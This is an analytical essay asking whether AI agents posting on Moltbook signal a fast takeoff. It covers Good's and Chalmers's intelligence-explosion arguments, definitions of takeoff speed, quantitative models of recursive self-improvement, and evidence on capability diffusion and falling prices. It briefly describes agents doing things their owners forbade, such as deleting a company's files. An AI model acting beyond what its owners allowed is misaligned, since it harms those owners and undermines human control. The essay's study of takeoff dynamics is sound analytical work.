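# Can a fast AI takeoff be recognised from agents coordinating online?

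## What a fast takeoff is and why agents online were taken for one

In a fast takeoff, AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence too quickly for institutions to respond. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. In early 2026, some prominent people thought a fast takeoff might be starting on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post to one another. Elon Musk described the site as the "very early stages of the singularity", and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called it "takeoff-adjacent" before he backtracked (Associated Press, 2026).

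An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer) or a messaging account. A chatbot only answers a message and waits for the next one. If you ask for a cheap flight, a chatbot writes some advice, while an agent opens the airline's site, compares fares, fills in the form and emails you the receipt. Both may use the same underlying model, but the agent has extra software that carries out each action, returns the result to the model and lets it choose the next action. So an agent can do much more in the world than a chatbot without being any more intelligent. Most of what the Moltbook agents did was mundane. They posted about the work they were doing for their owners, according to Axios' *No humans needed* (2026), and Fortune (2026) mentions posts on how to automate Android phones.

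The theory of takeoff rests on a claim about who designs the next AI, and it doesn't require many machines to interact online. Even so, people understandably thought of a takeoff when they saw a site where machines post to one another while humans watch. It resembles the start of a familiar scenario in which an AI spreads to other computers over the internet and uses the extra processing power to make itself more capable.

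### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument from there has four steps.

1. Suppose that people build such a machine.
2. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so the machine surpasses people at that too.
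3. It can therefore design a machine better than any that people could design. People designed the first machine, so the new one is better than the first.
4. The new machine is a better designer still, and the step repeats.

Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The loop, in which AI is used to build better AI that then does the same, is now usually called recursive self-improvement. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, points out that recursive self-improvement could be gradual, at least at the start, and that human researchers could make a sudden jump to superintelligence without it.

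Good began with a machine already far more intelligent than people. *The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), needs only a first AI that is more intelligent than any human. The gap in intelligence between that AI and its creator is δ. If every system in the line can build a successor at least δ more intelligent than itself, then enough generations will reach superintelligence, which Chalmers places as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. A hundred generations are enough if a hundred steps of size δ cover the distance, so the line need not continue forever. The argument assumes that greater intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis, and diminishing returns could make it false.

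Chalmers argues that the case for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on intelligence being a single thing. It needs only some capacity that helps a system build other systems with more of that capacity, and he suggests programming ability as a candidate. Other abilities will increase rapidly with it only to the extent that they correlate with it, or with the ability to build systems that have them. This matters for interpreting agents online because skill at building AI might be such a capacity, but no one has shown that fluent conversation between machines is one.

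Good's four steps include no timescale. Chalmers adds speed to the argument with another premise, that the later systems will run on hardware much faster than the human brain. Even then, he cautiously defines "soon after" as "within decades", although he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable for the last stage. He also allows for what he calls defeaters: a disaster, a lack of will to go on, or a deliberate decision to stop the research. Good himself thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but no one did.

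People often confuse Good's argument with a different one that does yield a timetable. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of the designers' work, and that AIs take over the design. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … comes to four years, so an unlimited number of doublings would fit within four years. Physical limits would end the process long before that, as Chalmers notes. He calls this a speed explosion and treats it as logically independent of the intelligence explosion, since designers can get faster without getting cleverer.

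The word "singularity" covers all of this. Chalmers finds a loose sense, in which ever more rapid technological change has unpredictable consequences, and a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. He reserves the word for Good's loop. According to Fortune, Musk went on in his post to say how little of the Sun's power we currently use, which suggests he meant something closer to the loose sense. Such a loose remark is hard to refute, but its looseness also means it gives little reason to believe that Good's loop has started.

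### How fast is fast

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In Daniel Kokotajlo's summary for the research group AI Impacts, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* explains that this duration is measured from human-level AI to superintelligence. Many later writers would also call a takeoff of several months, or even a year, fast.

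Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a different test in 2018. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. If the one-year doubling comes first, the takeoff is fast. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 per cent. At 3 per cent, which is closer to the usual rate of world growth, doubling takes over twenty years.

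Kokotajlo looked for historical cases in which output doubled in some number of years when it had never before doubled within four times that number. He found two apparent cases, neither of which was the industrial revolution. Output doubled in the thousand years after 4000 BC, when it had never before doubled in four thousand years or less. It probably made a similar jump between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture, although the records for that period are sparse.

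A takeoff that is "slow" in Christiano's sense can be quite alarming to live through. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers a case where AI can perfectly replace human labour and AI output triples every year. The table shows the calculation, with human output held constant to keep the sums simple.

| Year | AI output at year's end, as a share of human output | Growth of world output during the year |
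|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 2% |
| 2 | 11% | 7% |
| 3 | 33% | 20% |
| 4 | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | 300% | 100% |

World output almost doubles over the first four years, and any ordinary growth in human output is enough to complete the doubling. So this counts as a slow takeoff, even though the economy goes from unremarkable growth to a doubling within five years. If AI output had grown tenfold each year instead, the first one-year doubling would have begun when AI output was only an eighth of human output. World output would have risen by little more than an eighth over the previous four years, so the takeoff would count as fast by Christiano's test. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* objects that "slow" has come to mean smooth, while most readers take it to mean long.

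Bostrom's classes are based on what AI can do and Christiano's test on the economy, so they can classify the same events differently. Suppose AI somewhat short of human level spreads through offices and factories and doubles world output in four years, and then one laboratory's model goes from human level to superintelligence over a weekend. That takeoff is fast by Bostrom's classes but slow by Christiano's test, because the four-year doubling came first. Now suppose AI takes thirty years to go from human level to superintelligence while licensing rules keep it out of most work. Governments then lift the rules, and output doubles within a year, with no four-year doubling before it. That takeoff is slow by Bostrom's classes but fast by Christiano's test.

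A person can expect very fast economic growth without believing in Good's loop. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map the debates about AI risk, treats an intelligence explosion and economic growth as separate questions and records where several people stand on both. Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects a sudden takeoff, both expect an intelligence explosion. The economist Robin Hanson does not, but he still expects an economy that doubles every few weeks or months.

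In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson measures takeoff differently, from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Assuming the latter arrives by 2100, he gave about a 50 per cent chance that takeoff would last less than three years and about a 25 per cent chance that it would last less than one, but warned that these numbers were not robust. Because his definition starts takeoff well before human-level AI, a person who says that takeoff is in its "early stages" might be right by Davidson's definition and wrong by Bostrom's. Nobody can assess the claim until that person specifies a definition.

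I think the measure of ability, though vaguer, is more useful than Christiano's test for judging a claim while events are still going on. Statistics on world output arrive late, and AI could do irreversible damage before they change. Christiano's test is better suited to settling the argument afterwards.

### Three claims that people run together

Capability diffusion is the spread of abilities that AI already has to more users, more copies and more uses. For example, a phone app that translates menus might grow from a thousand users in spring to ten million by autumn. Restaurants in Lisbon would look different, with tourists at every table holding a phone over the menu, but the app would translate no better than it did in spring.

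AI can spread very quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that each year the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5 times, while the cost of running a model of fixed ability falls about tenfold. Together, these trends would let companies run about 25 times as many copies after one year, and some 600 times as many after two, without any single copy becoming more able. A crowd of agents where there was none a year ago is therefore roughly what existing trends would produce. The paper also argues that numbers matter eventually, because enough copies set to research would do a great deal of it, but that depends on whether the copies are doing research.

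When people say that agents online are the start of a takeoff, they usually have one or more of the following in mind.

- **Agents are numerous.** This is a matter of counting, and diffusion alone can make it true.
- **Agents are out of control.** They do things that their owners did not ask for or had forbidden. An agent of quite modest ability can do this, for instance by deleting a company's files while trying to tidy them.
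- **AI is rapidly improving itself.** AI does the work of making better AI, and each gain brings on the next one sooner. This alone is Good's loop.

Any of these can hold without the others. A million copies of last year's model can be numerous without being more capable or disobedient. A few hundred closely supervised agents designing a laboratory's next model would be far stronger evidence of a takeoff than any website, even if they never posted publicly or disobeyed. Good also treated control as separate from the explosion, which in his picture can happen whether or not the machine is docile. Chalmers quotes his line that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make. Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (The Decoder) includes the rest of the sentence, which adds the condition that the machine is "docile enough" to explain to people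 how they can control it.

The claims also call for different responses. Agents that break their owners' rules are a security problem today, and nobody should have to prove a takeoff before dealing with them.

### The order of checks

It is better to first assume that a report is accurate, and ask later whether the agents are real. Many reports would show no takeoff even if every word were true, and one can find that out without investigating the agents.

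1. Pin the claim down. Which of the three claims is it, which clock does it use, and what would have to be true of AI development for a takeoff to be under way?
2. Ask whether the agents did anything that AI could not do before. If they did not, the report describes diffusion.
3. Look for a route from the activity to the making of better AI, such as agents that write training code, run experiments or obtain computing power for research.
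4. Find out who was acting. Some people on Moltbook appear to have been posing as AI, as the Associated Press noted. Check too whether the agents changed what they did in response to one another or merely posted side by side.
5. If they did coordinate, work out what their coordination shows about their abilities, and how probable the same behaviour would have been with no takeoff under way.
6. Turn from the agents to the places where self-improvement would show first, above all the companies that build frontier models (the most capable in existence at the time), and see whether progress there keeps speeding up even with the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power held fixed.

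## Stating what would have to be true for a takeoff to be under way

AI already helps people build AI, but that alone doesn't make a takeoff. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of an older loop, in which better computer chips power better tools for designing chips. That loop hasn't led to runaway progress in chips. Research tends to get harder as it goes on, because people find the easy improvements first. A takeoff of the kind Good described needs each gain in AI to speed up research by more than the growing difficulty slows it down.

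Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn this into a condition with quantities that someone could in principle measure.

### When a loop is strong enough

The starting case is research done entirely by people. Algorithmic efficiency, A, measures how little computing power a company needs to train a model of a given ability. If the company can match last year's model with half the computing power, A has doubled. Past discoveries can speed up research by supplying better tools, or slow it down by leaving fewer easy discoveries to make.

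Suppose A stands at 100 and the researchers add 20 in a year, so A is growing at 20 per cent. When A reaches 200, they must add 40 a year to keep that rate. Adding 30 would slow growth to 15 per cent, even though 30 is more than the 20 they added at first, and adding 50 would raise it to 25 per cent.

Economists express this with an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one per cent change in another. The relevant elasticity here is that of yearly additions to A with respect to A. When it equals 1, the additions rise in proportion to A and the growth rate stays constant. Above 1, growth speeds up even if the number of researchers stays the same. According to studies that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the elasticity is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady progress there has needed more and more research effort.

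When AI does some of the research, more capable models help to find better algorithms, and better algorithms raise the capability, C, of the models that a company can train on the same computers. A then affects its own growth by two routes, which take three numbers to describe.

- d is the direct elasticity, the effect of past discoveries on new ones.
- p is the percentage rise in capability from a one per cent rise in A.
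- q is the percentage rise in the yearly additions to A from a one per cent rise in capability.

A one per cent rise in A brings p per cent more capability, which in turn brings p × q per cent more research output. The direct effect comes on top. Acceleration therefore sustains itself when

**d + p × q > 1**

Capability has no natural unit. A different scale would change both p and q but not their product, so the choice of scale doesn't affect the answer.

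The condition holds the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power fixed, but in practice both have been growing fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Such growth could produce very fast progress even if AI contributed nothing to research.

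For a fast takeoff to have begun through Good's loop, the sum must exceed 1 now and stay high enough for long enough to carry AI from human level to superintelligence within about a year. Evidence that AI does a large share of the research doesn't establish this. Cunningham and colleagues dispute Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Machines could take over all the research and still leave the sum below 1. Each generation would then design a better one, as Good expected, but each equal proportional improvement would take longer than the last. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration puts the sum below 1 at present, though rising.

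### Fizzling, steady and accelerating growth

The table gives one invented example of each possible outcome. In all three, d is 0.2, p is 0.8 and the first doubling of A takes a year. Only q differs, so AI helps research a little in the first row, more in the second and a great deal in the third.

| Outcome | q | d + p × q | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
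| Fizzling | 0.5 | 0.6 | 12 months | 16 months | 21 months | 36 months | 12 years |
| Steady | 1.0 | 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Accelerating | 1.5 | 1.4 | 12 months | 9 months | 7 months | 4 months | 1 month |

Each doubling of A needs twice as many additions as the last. In the fizzling case, the yearly additions rise by a factor of 2 to the power 0.6, or about 1.52, when A doubles, so the next doubling takes 2 ÷ 1.52, or about 1.32, times as long. In the steady case, the yearly additions also double, so the next doubling takes the same time. In the accelerating case, they rise 2.64-fold, so the next doubling takes about three quarters of the time.

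"Fizzling" is slightly unfair, because even in that row A doubles ten times, a thousandfold improvement, in about 47 years. The same ten doublings take ten years in the steady row and just under four in the accelerating row. If the accelerating row went on forever, all its doublings would fit into about 50 months, much as in Chalmers's speed explosion.

The first doubling is the same in all three rows, so someone who saw only that year of progress could not tell which row applied.

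### Shortages that weaken the loop

The table keeps the elasticities constant, which real research is unlikely to do. As AI improves, something else can become scarce, and q falls.

Human labour may well limit a takeoff if AI can do only some research tasks, because people still have to do the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research as a large set of tasks that all have to get done. Under the paper's assumption about how far one task can substitute for another, even unlimited AI labour raises research output only about sixfold while people still have to do half the tasks, and about 370-fold while they have to do a tenth.

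It isn't enough either for AI to learn more of the tasks if each copy still needs as much computing power as before. The company would then be spreading the same computers over more work, and its supply of automated researchers wouldn't have grown. Tadepalli therefore requires both that AI take over the remaining human tasks fast enough and that research output per unit of computing power rise fast enough. The slower of these two improvements sets the pace. Both conditions hold in 49 per cent of his simulations, though the model leaves out possible shortages of computing power for training and experiments.

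In the simpler models, enough weak researchers can replace one strong researcher. Tadepalli points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds that implausible. More agents add research labour, but they don't by themselves extend the range of research tasks that AI can do.

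Coordinating many agents is a further problem, and AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects it to hold progress back. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he writes that a researcher can gain a lot from three or four agents working on different parts of a problem, and some people can get more from 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. He expects the models to have the same difficulty soon, partly because similar models propose similar solutions. Lambert accepts that AI might soon replace most remote workers, but he still expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential because friction reduces the gains.

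AI might get better at organising its own work. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) treats the ability to divide, coordinate and recombine research as a technology that can itself improve. In its example, engineers want to double a robot factory's productivity. However many engineers join the team, they can't do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Better simulators might let them run many tests at once. If methods of coordination improve at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the usual forecasts still stand. If they improve more slowly, an explosion may take longer, or automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely. Hardly anyone has studied which case applies.

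Data can also run short. Companies have improved their models by filtering the text they train on, but Cunningham and colleagues suspect this gives a one-time boost. Data for the later stages of training may be easier to expand, and AI could help make it. They also cite an argument that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from existing data, in which case data might not become a bottleneck.

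AI might also improve only part of the process. Suppose training a model takes two necessary steps, each using 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI cuts that step's computing needs by a factor of ten, the total falls from 100 units to 55. If it cuts them by a factor of a thousand, the total is still slightly above 50. Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to produce "growth spurts", in which progress meets the condition for a while and then stalls until AI can help with the other step.

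A spurt might also stay narrow. AI could become extremely good at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result, without becoming much better at law, medicine or running a company. The loop requires only the skills that help with AI research, while superintelligence requires nearly all the others too. An acceleration in A could be real and still not amount to a takeoff, unless the gains spread to those other skills.

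### The dispute over computing power for experiments

The most contested shortage is of computers to run experiments. People who expect an explosion from software alone argue that clever researchers can make do with fewer experiments by choosing them better, or by running small ones and extrapolating. Sceptics answer that ideas eventually have to be tested at scale, and that a million brilliant AI researchers would mostly be waiting for the same machines.

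Whether a software explosion is possible depends largely on how easily research labour can replace computing power, which economists measure with an elasticity of substitution. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) show that an explosion is at least possible if the elasticity is above 1, because the two are then substitutes and plenty of labour can make up for a lack of computing power. Below 1, they are complements, like drivers and buses, and fixed computing power caps research effort however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require past discoveries to speed up new ones so strongly that human researchers alone could set it off, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

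One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour is based on the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over that time. If companies respond to such a change by buying a lot more computing power per employee, the two are probably good substitutes. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, well above the threshold of 1 for substitutes.

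Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, counting experiments near the size of the frontier model instead of raw computing power. They did this because frontier models have grown, so a realistic experiment now needs more computing power than it used to. With the same companies and years, they got the opposite answer, an estimate of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

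Neither estimate deserves much confidence. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year with data. The only reported figure for research computing power was OpenAI's for 2024, a third of its training power, and the paper applies that ratio to every company and year. It warns that the estimate based on frontier experiments could therefore be badly wrong, since the method in effect assumes that the number of such experiments never changed. The estimate of 2.58 is also fragile, because in one check a different way of calculating the price of computing power lowers it to 0.89, just on the side of complements.

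Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They also argue that the historical record may be a poor guide to whether software progress would slow if computing power stopped growing. Many past algorithmic advances have helped mainly in large training runs, which suggests that it would. But researchers may have looked for such advances because their computing power kept growing, and an AI told to improve itself on a fixed set of machines might look for other kinds of advances.

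### Burtsev's reproduction number

The mathematician's habit of asking whether a disturbance grows or dies away gives another form of the condition. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a reproduction number, similar in spirit to the one epidemiologists use for infections:

**R = χa/σ**

The recursive gain, a, is how strongly an improvement in AI's research ability would raise later research productivity if none of the gain were lost. Operational closure, χ, is the fraction of that gain, between 0 and 1, that survives testing, integration, training and deployment to reach the next system. Frontier hardness, σ, is how quickly research gets harder as capability advances. A small improvement leads to a larger one in later rounds of development when R exceeds 1, and its effect dies away when R is below 1.

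Suppose an improvement could make later research 6 per cent more productive, but only half of that gain reaches the research. If the next problems are also harder, and this lowers productivity by 2 per cent, R is 3 divided by 2, or 1.5. If human reviewers fell behind and only a third of the gain got through, R would drop to 1 with no change in the AI.

Burtsev notes that this is close to the condition of Cunningham and colleagues. When d is below 1, their inequality also requires p × q ÷ (1 − d) to exceed 1. The top of that fraction is the gain that comes back through AI, and the bottom is the slowdown from harder problems. The fraction equals 0.5, 1 and 1.5 for the three invented cases in the earlier table. Burtsev adds a delay, because an improvement has to go through development before it helps anyone build the next model.

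Burtsev ran scenarios with different strengths of feedback, measuring capability on a scale from 0, today's level, to 1, the limit of the current approach to AI. He placed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across many tasks, at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. The scenarios differ only in a. The highest value of R follows from his formula.

| Recursive gain, a | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
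|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

The table shows how differently the same starting point can turn out, but its figures are not forecasts. Burtsev chose 24 years for the row without feedback so that AGI would arrive around 2050, roughly in line with expert surveys. The positions of the two thresholds are illustrative, and nobody has directly measured the gain, closure or hardness he uses.

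Only the last row would count as a fast takeoff, defined as one that takes about a year or less. With a gain of 3, R barely rises above 1 and falls below it again well before AGI. Going from AGI to superintelligence then takes 12 years instead of 72, even without self-amplification, because AI still helps with the research and earlier progress isn't lost. Even with a gain of 0.5, where R never comes near 1, superintelligence arrives 22 years sooner than without feedback.

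In these scenarios R eventually falls because research gets very hard near the limit. A new scientific approach could move the limit out and start another period of amplification. An episode of self-amplification can therefore be real but temporary, like the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

### Why fast progress doesn't settle the matter

It is tempting to suppose that self-amplification would announce itself. Burtsev shows why it might not. Imagine that a laboratory makes a small one-off improvement, and compare its later progress with what would have happened otherwise. Near the threshold, the gap between the two paths grows each year at a rate of roughly

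**vσ(R − 1) ÷ (1 + vσRτ)**

Here v is the speed at which capability is advancing, and τ is the delay in years before an improvement helps with further research. The product vσ is the rate at which research gets harder over time.

If vσ is 1 a year, R is 1.1 and the delay is half a year, the top of the fraction is 0.1 and the bottom is 1.55, so the gap grows by about 6.5 per cent a year and takes about 11 years to double. If R is 0.9 instead, the gap shrinks by about 7 per cent a year. Only the first process amplifies itself, but a year after the improvement the gap would be about 107 per cent of its original size in the first case and 93 per cent in the second, a difference too small for anyone to see in a chart of test scores.

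The difference is easier to see when R is larger. If R is 2 and the other numbers stay the same, Burtsev's full equation gives a doubling time of about 1.3 years for the gap. Adding researchers or computers could shorten that, but at this R it can't fall below the half-year delay unless the laboratory also shortens its development cycle.

It is just as easy to mistake fast progress for self-amplification. Money, chips and human effort can all make progress very fast while R stays below 1. In the basic model, they speed up both the gains from feedback and the exhaustion of easy problems, so the balance between the two doesn't change. Burtsev concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification. Detecting it would require following several rounds of development and checking whether improvements in AI's research ability are becoming better at producing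 further improvements.

Astonishing progress this year doesn't show that a takeoff has started. Ordinary-looking progress isn't a reason to stop worrying either, since R could have passed 1 some time ago. Even a steep rise in AI's measured abilities can't settle the question, and a busy website full of agents is weaker evidence still.

### Loops that cross between laboratories

So far R has described a single laboratory, or a whole industry treated as one. But laboratories also read one another's papers, hire one another's staff and use one another's tools. Burtsev extends the model to include these transfers and finds that a group of laboratories can amplify its own improvements even if no member could alone.

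Two laboratories can be above the threshold together even if neither is alone. In another example with invented numbers, an improvement worth 1 unit at either laboratory leads to further improvements worth 0.8 units there and 0.3 units at the other. If each laboratory worked alone, the effects would die away. But if both start with 1 unit, each has 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 units in the next round, which is more than it started with. For larger networks, Burtsev puts all such transfers in a matrix and calculates its spectral radius, which for these matrices is the factor by which improvements eventually multiply each round. The group amplifies its gains if that factor exceeds 1.

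He compares three such worlds. Where closed laboratories share little, the first superintelligence arrives 6.1 years after the first AGI. In an open system with strong sharing, the interval is 2.8 years, even though research effort is a fifth lower than in the closed laboratories and no member is above the threshold alone. A contest between global blocs, with a fifth more effort than the closed laboratories but slow, uneven sharing, reaches AGI first and then takes about 4.4 years to reach superintelligence. The comparison shows that looking inside one company at a time could miss a loop, and agents that pass research methods to one another online could in principle form part of one. The numbers depend on his illustrative settings, so they don't show that openness is dangerous or that secrecy is safe.

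### Loops that run through chips and money

The software condition keeps computing power fixed, but in a longer takeoff AI could also help to supply more of it. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops, which run at very different speeds.

In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, data and other techniques behind AI. The main delay is training a new frontier model, which took about three months when they wrote, although companies can make some improvements to an existing model much faster. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips. Factories then need many months to adopt the new technology and produce enough of the chips to matter. In the chip production loop, AI and robots do the work of making more chips, from mining the raw materials to building and running the factories. New factories take years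 to build.

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over software research first, then the development of chip technology, then chip production. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can collect the data they need from their own staff. Much knowledge of chip-making passes from master to apprentice at other firms, which makes it harder for AI companies to collect. Chip production also needs capable robots, and robotics has progressed fairly slowly.

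The slower loops may well be stronger. Once AI has fully automated the work, the essay puts the chance that progress accelerates at about 50 per cent with the software loop alone, 75 per cent with chip technology added and 90 per cent with all three. The last figure rests on the reasoning that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and that output more than doubles if they also improve the design. These odds are judgements that leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. The essay also allows for an explosion without sustained acceleration, if replacing human researchers gave AI progress one very large push.

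Failure of the software condition wouldn't rule out an eventual takeoff, but it would change what to look for. A claim that a takeoff began among online agents last week has to be about software, or about a long process that has barely started, because it can hardly be about new chip factories.

More capable AI also earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which in turn help produce more capable AI. Cunningham and colleagues think this feedback loop is clearly already operating inside AI companies. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies the loop together with the way research in one field helps research in others. It finds that growth becomes explosive when these technological and economic loops are jointly strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, so software research does not have to overcome them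 alone.

In one simple simulation, AI fully automates software research and just 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and modelled growth becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks don't overturn the result so long as AI keeps taking over tasks fast enough. The result depends heavily on that condition, and even more on the starting assumption that software research is fully automated. Anyone relying on this route needs evidence of how much research AI has taken over and how quickly its share is rising, both inside AI companies and in the industries that supply them.

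## Separating the spread of existing ability from growth in ability

Suppose that AI agents complete a hundred times as much work on some public site in June as they did in January. The amount of work is the product of three numbers:

**completed actions = number of agents × actions per agent × success per action**

An action here is anything an agent attempts for its owner, such as answering an email or booking a table. The number of agents and how many actions each one attempts depend heavily on cost, convenience and fashion, while the share of actions that succeed depends more directly on ability.

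### A hundredfold rise with no new ability

In this invented example, the model behind the agents stays the same from January to June.

| | January | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 2,000 | 50,000 | 25-fold |
| Actions per agent per day | 10 | 40 | 4-fold |
| Success per action | 50% | 50% | none |
| Completed actions per day | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100-fold |

Twenty-five times as many agents, each attempting four times as many tasks, complete a hundred times as much work at the same success rate. Better agents could not have added much to this rise, because the success rate can't exceed 100 per cent. If it started at 50 per cent, improvement could at most have doubled the total. Improvement could explain a hundredfold rise by itself only if the agents had at first failed at least 99 per cent of their tasks.

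People watching a public site can see how much the agents do but usually have little idea how much of it succeeds. Even the number of agents can mislead. Soon after Moltbook opened, Tech Brew reported that it had over 1.5 million registered agents but only about 530,000 posts and comments, roughly one for every three agents.

The arithmetic doesn't show why each number grew. Owners may have installed agents because a new model had just become good enough to trust with their email, in which case the number of agents grew because ability did. Ability can also grow while the success rate stays steady, if owners give a better model harder work. A fair comparison therefore has to use the same tasks in January and June.

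### A free program that joined existing parts

Many of the agents on Moltbook ran on OpenClaw, a free program by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. He published the first version in November 2025 under the name Warelay, which became OpenClaw on 30 January 2026. OpenClaw is an agent framework, the software that turns a model into an agent. It runs on the owner's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as Signal or Telegram. The owner connects it to an existing model, such as Claude, DeepSeek or one of OpenAI's GPT models.

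By 2 March 2026, OpenClaw had 247,000 stars (roughly, bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub, and users had made 47,700 copies of its code to work on. These figures show how quickly interest spread, though they don't count running agents. Moltbook opened in late January, just as OpenClaw was becoming famous. Many agents could appear that week because thousands of people had found an easy way to run existing models.

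The World Wide Web had a similar start. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes how it quickly went from an obscure technical standard to a household name because computers, modems and telephone lines were already in place. OpenClaw likewise relies on models, messaging apps and email accounts that already existed.

OpenClaw also uses "skills", which are folders of instructions for particular tasks. Once somebody writes a good skill, thousands of agents can start doing the task within days, and an onlooker might think they had all learned it. Connecting last year's model to the same tools and skills could help show how much of the gain comes from the framework.

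### The falling price of the same ability

The price of running a model affects how much work owners give their agents. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) tracked the cost of reaching a given level of performance on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023, that cost has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

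*The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at doctoral level. In January 2025, an OpenAI model scored 75 per cent at a cost of about $0.30 a question. By mid-2026, a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, reached roughly the same score for $0.0004 a question. The $30 that once bought 100 answers now buys more than 70,000, at about the same accuracy.

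Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, find a slower fall in prices, of five- to tenfold a year, for the models with the best combinations of price and performance. Their data run from April 2024 to November 2025. Cheaper chips and competition between sellers account for part of the fall. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so sellers can't charge much more than their costs. After they also removed the effect of falling hardware prices, a fall of about threefold a year remained.

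Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates that the price at constant quality fell by only about 40 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale, whereas Roodman and Gundlach et al. track the cheapest ways to reach a given score. It also measures the price of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, rather than the price of completing a task. If the price of a token halves but a new model uses three times as many tokens for the same task, the task costs 50 per cent more.

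The cost of reaching a given score can also fall. In April 2025, a model needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. By December, a newer model needed about 5 million. Epoch AI calculates that the cost fell about threefold after allowing for the difference in token prices.

Zhu's data don't establish that the price of a completed task fell at constant quality. But the data are limited, because they apply token counts from July or August 2026 to all earlier months and cover only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier in Epoch's data. Zhu accepts that the data can't be used to test the 13-fold figure.

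Buyers who switch to the cheapest suitable model clearly pay much less than before for the same exam score. It is less certain how much the price of an agent's work has fallen, because a multiple-choice question is a poor proxy for a job that takes hundreds of steps.

### Downloadable models, more chips and more users

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. If that lag holds, an ability that appears in a company's paid model in March will appear in a downloadable model around July. People can then use it without an account that the company could suspend. A wave of new agents in the summer might therefore be using an ability that paid models already had in the spring. The gap has widened slightly since October 2025, so open models are not catching up.

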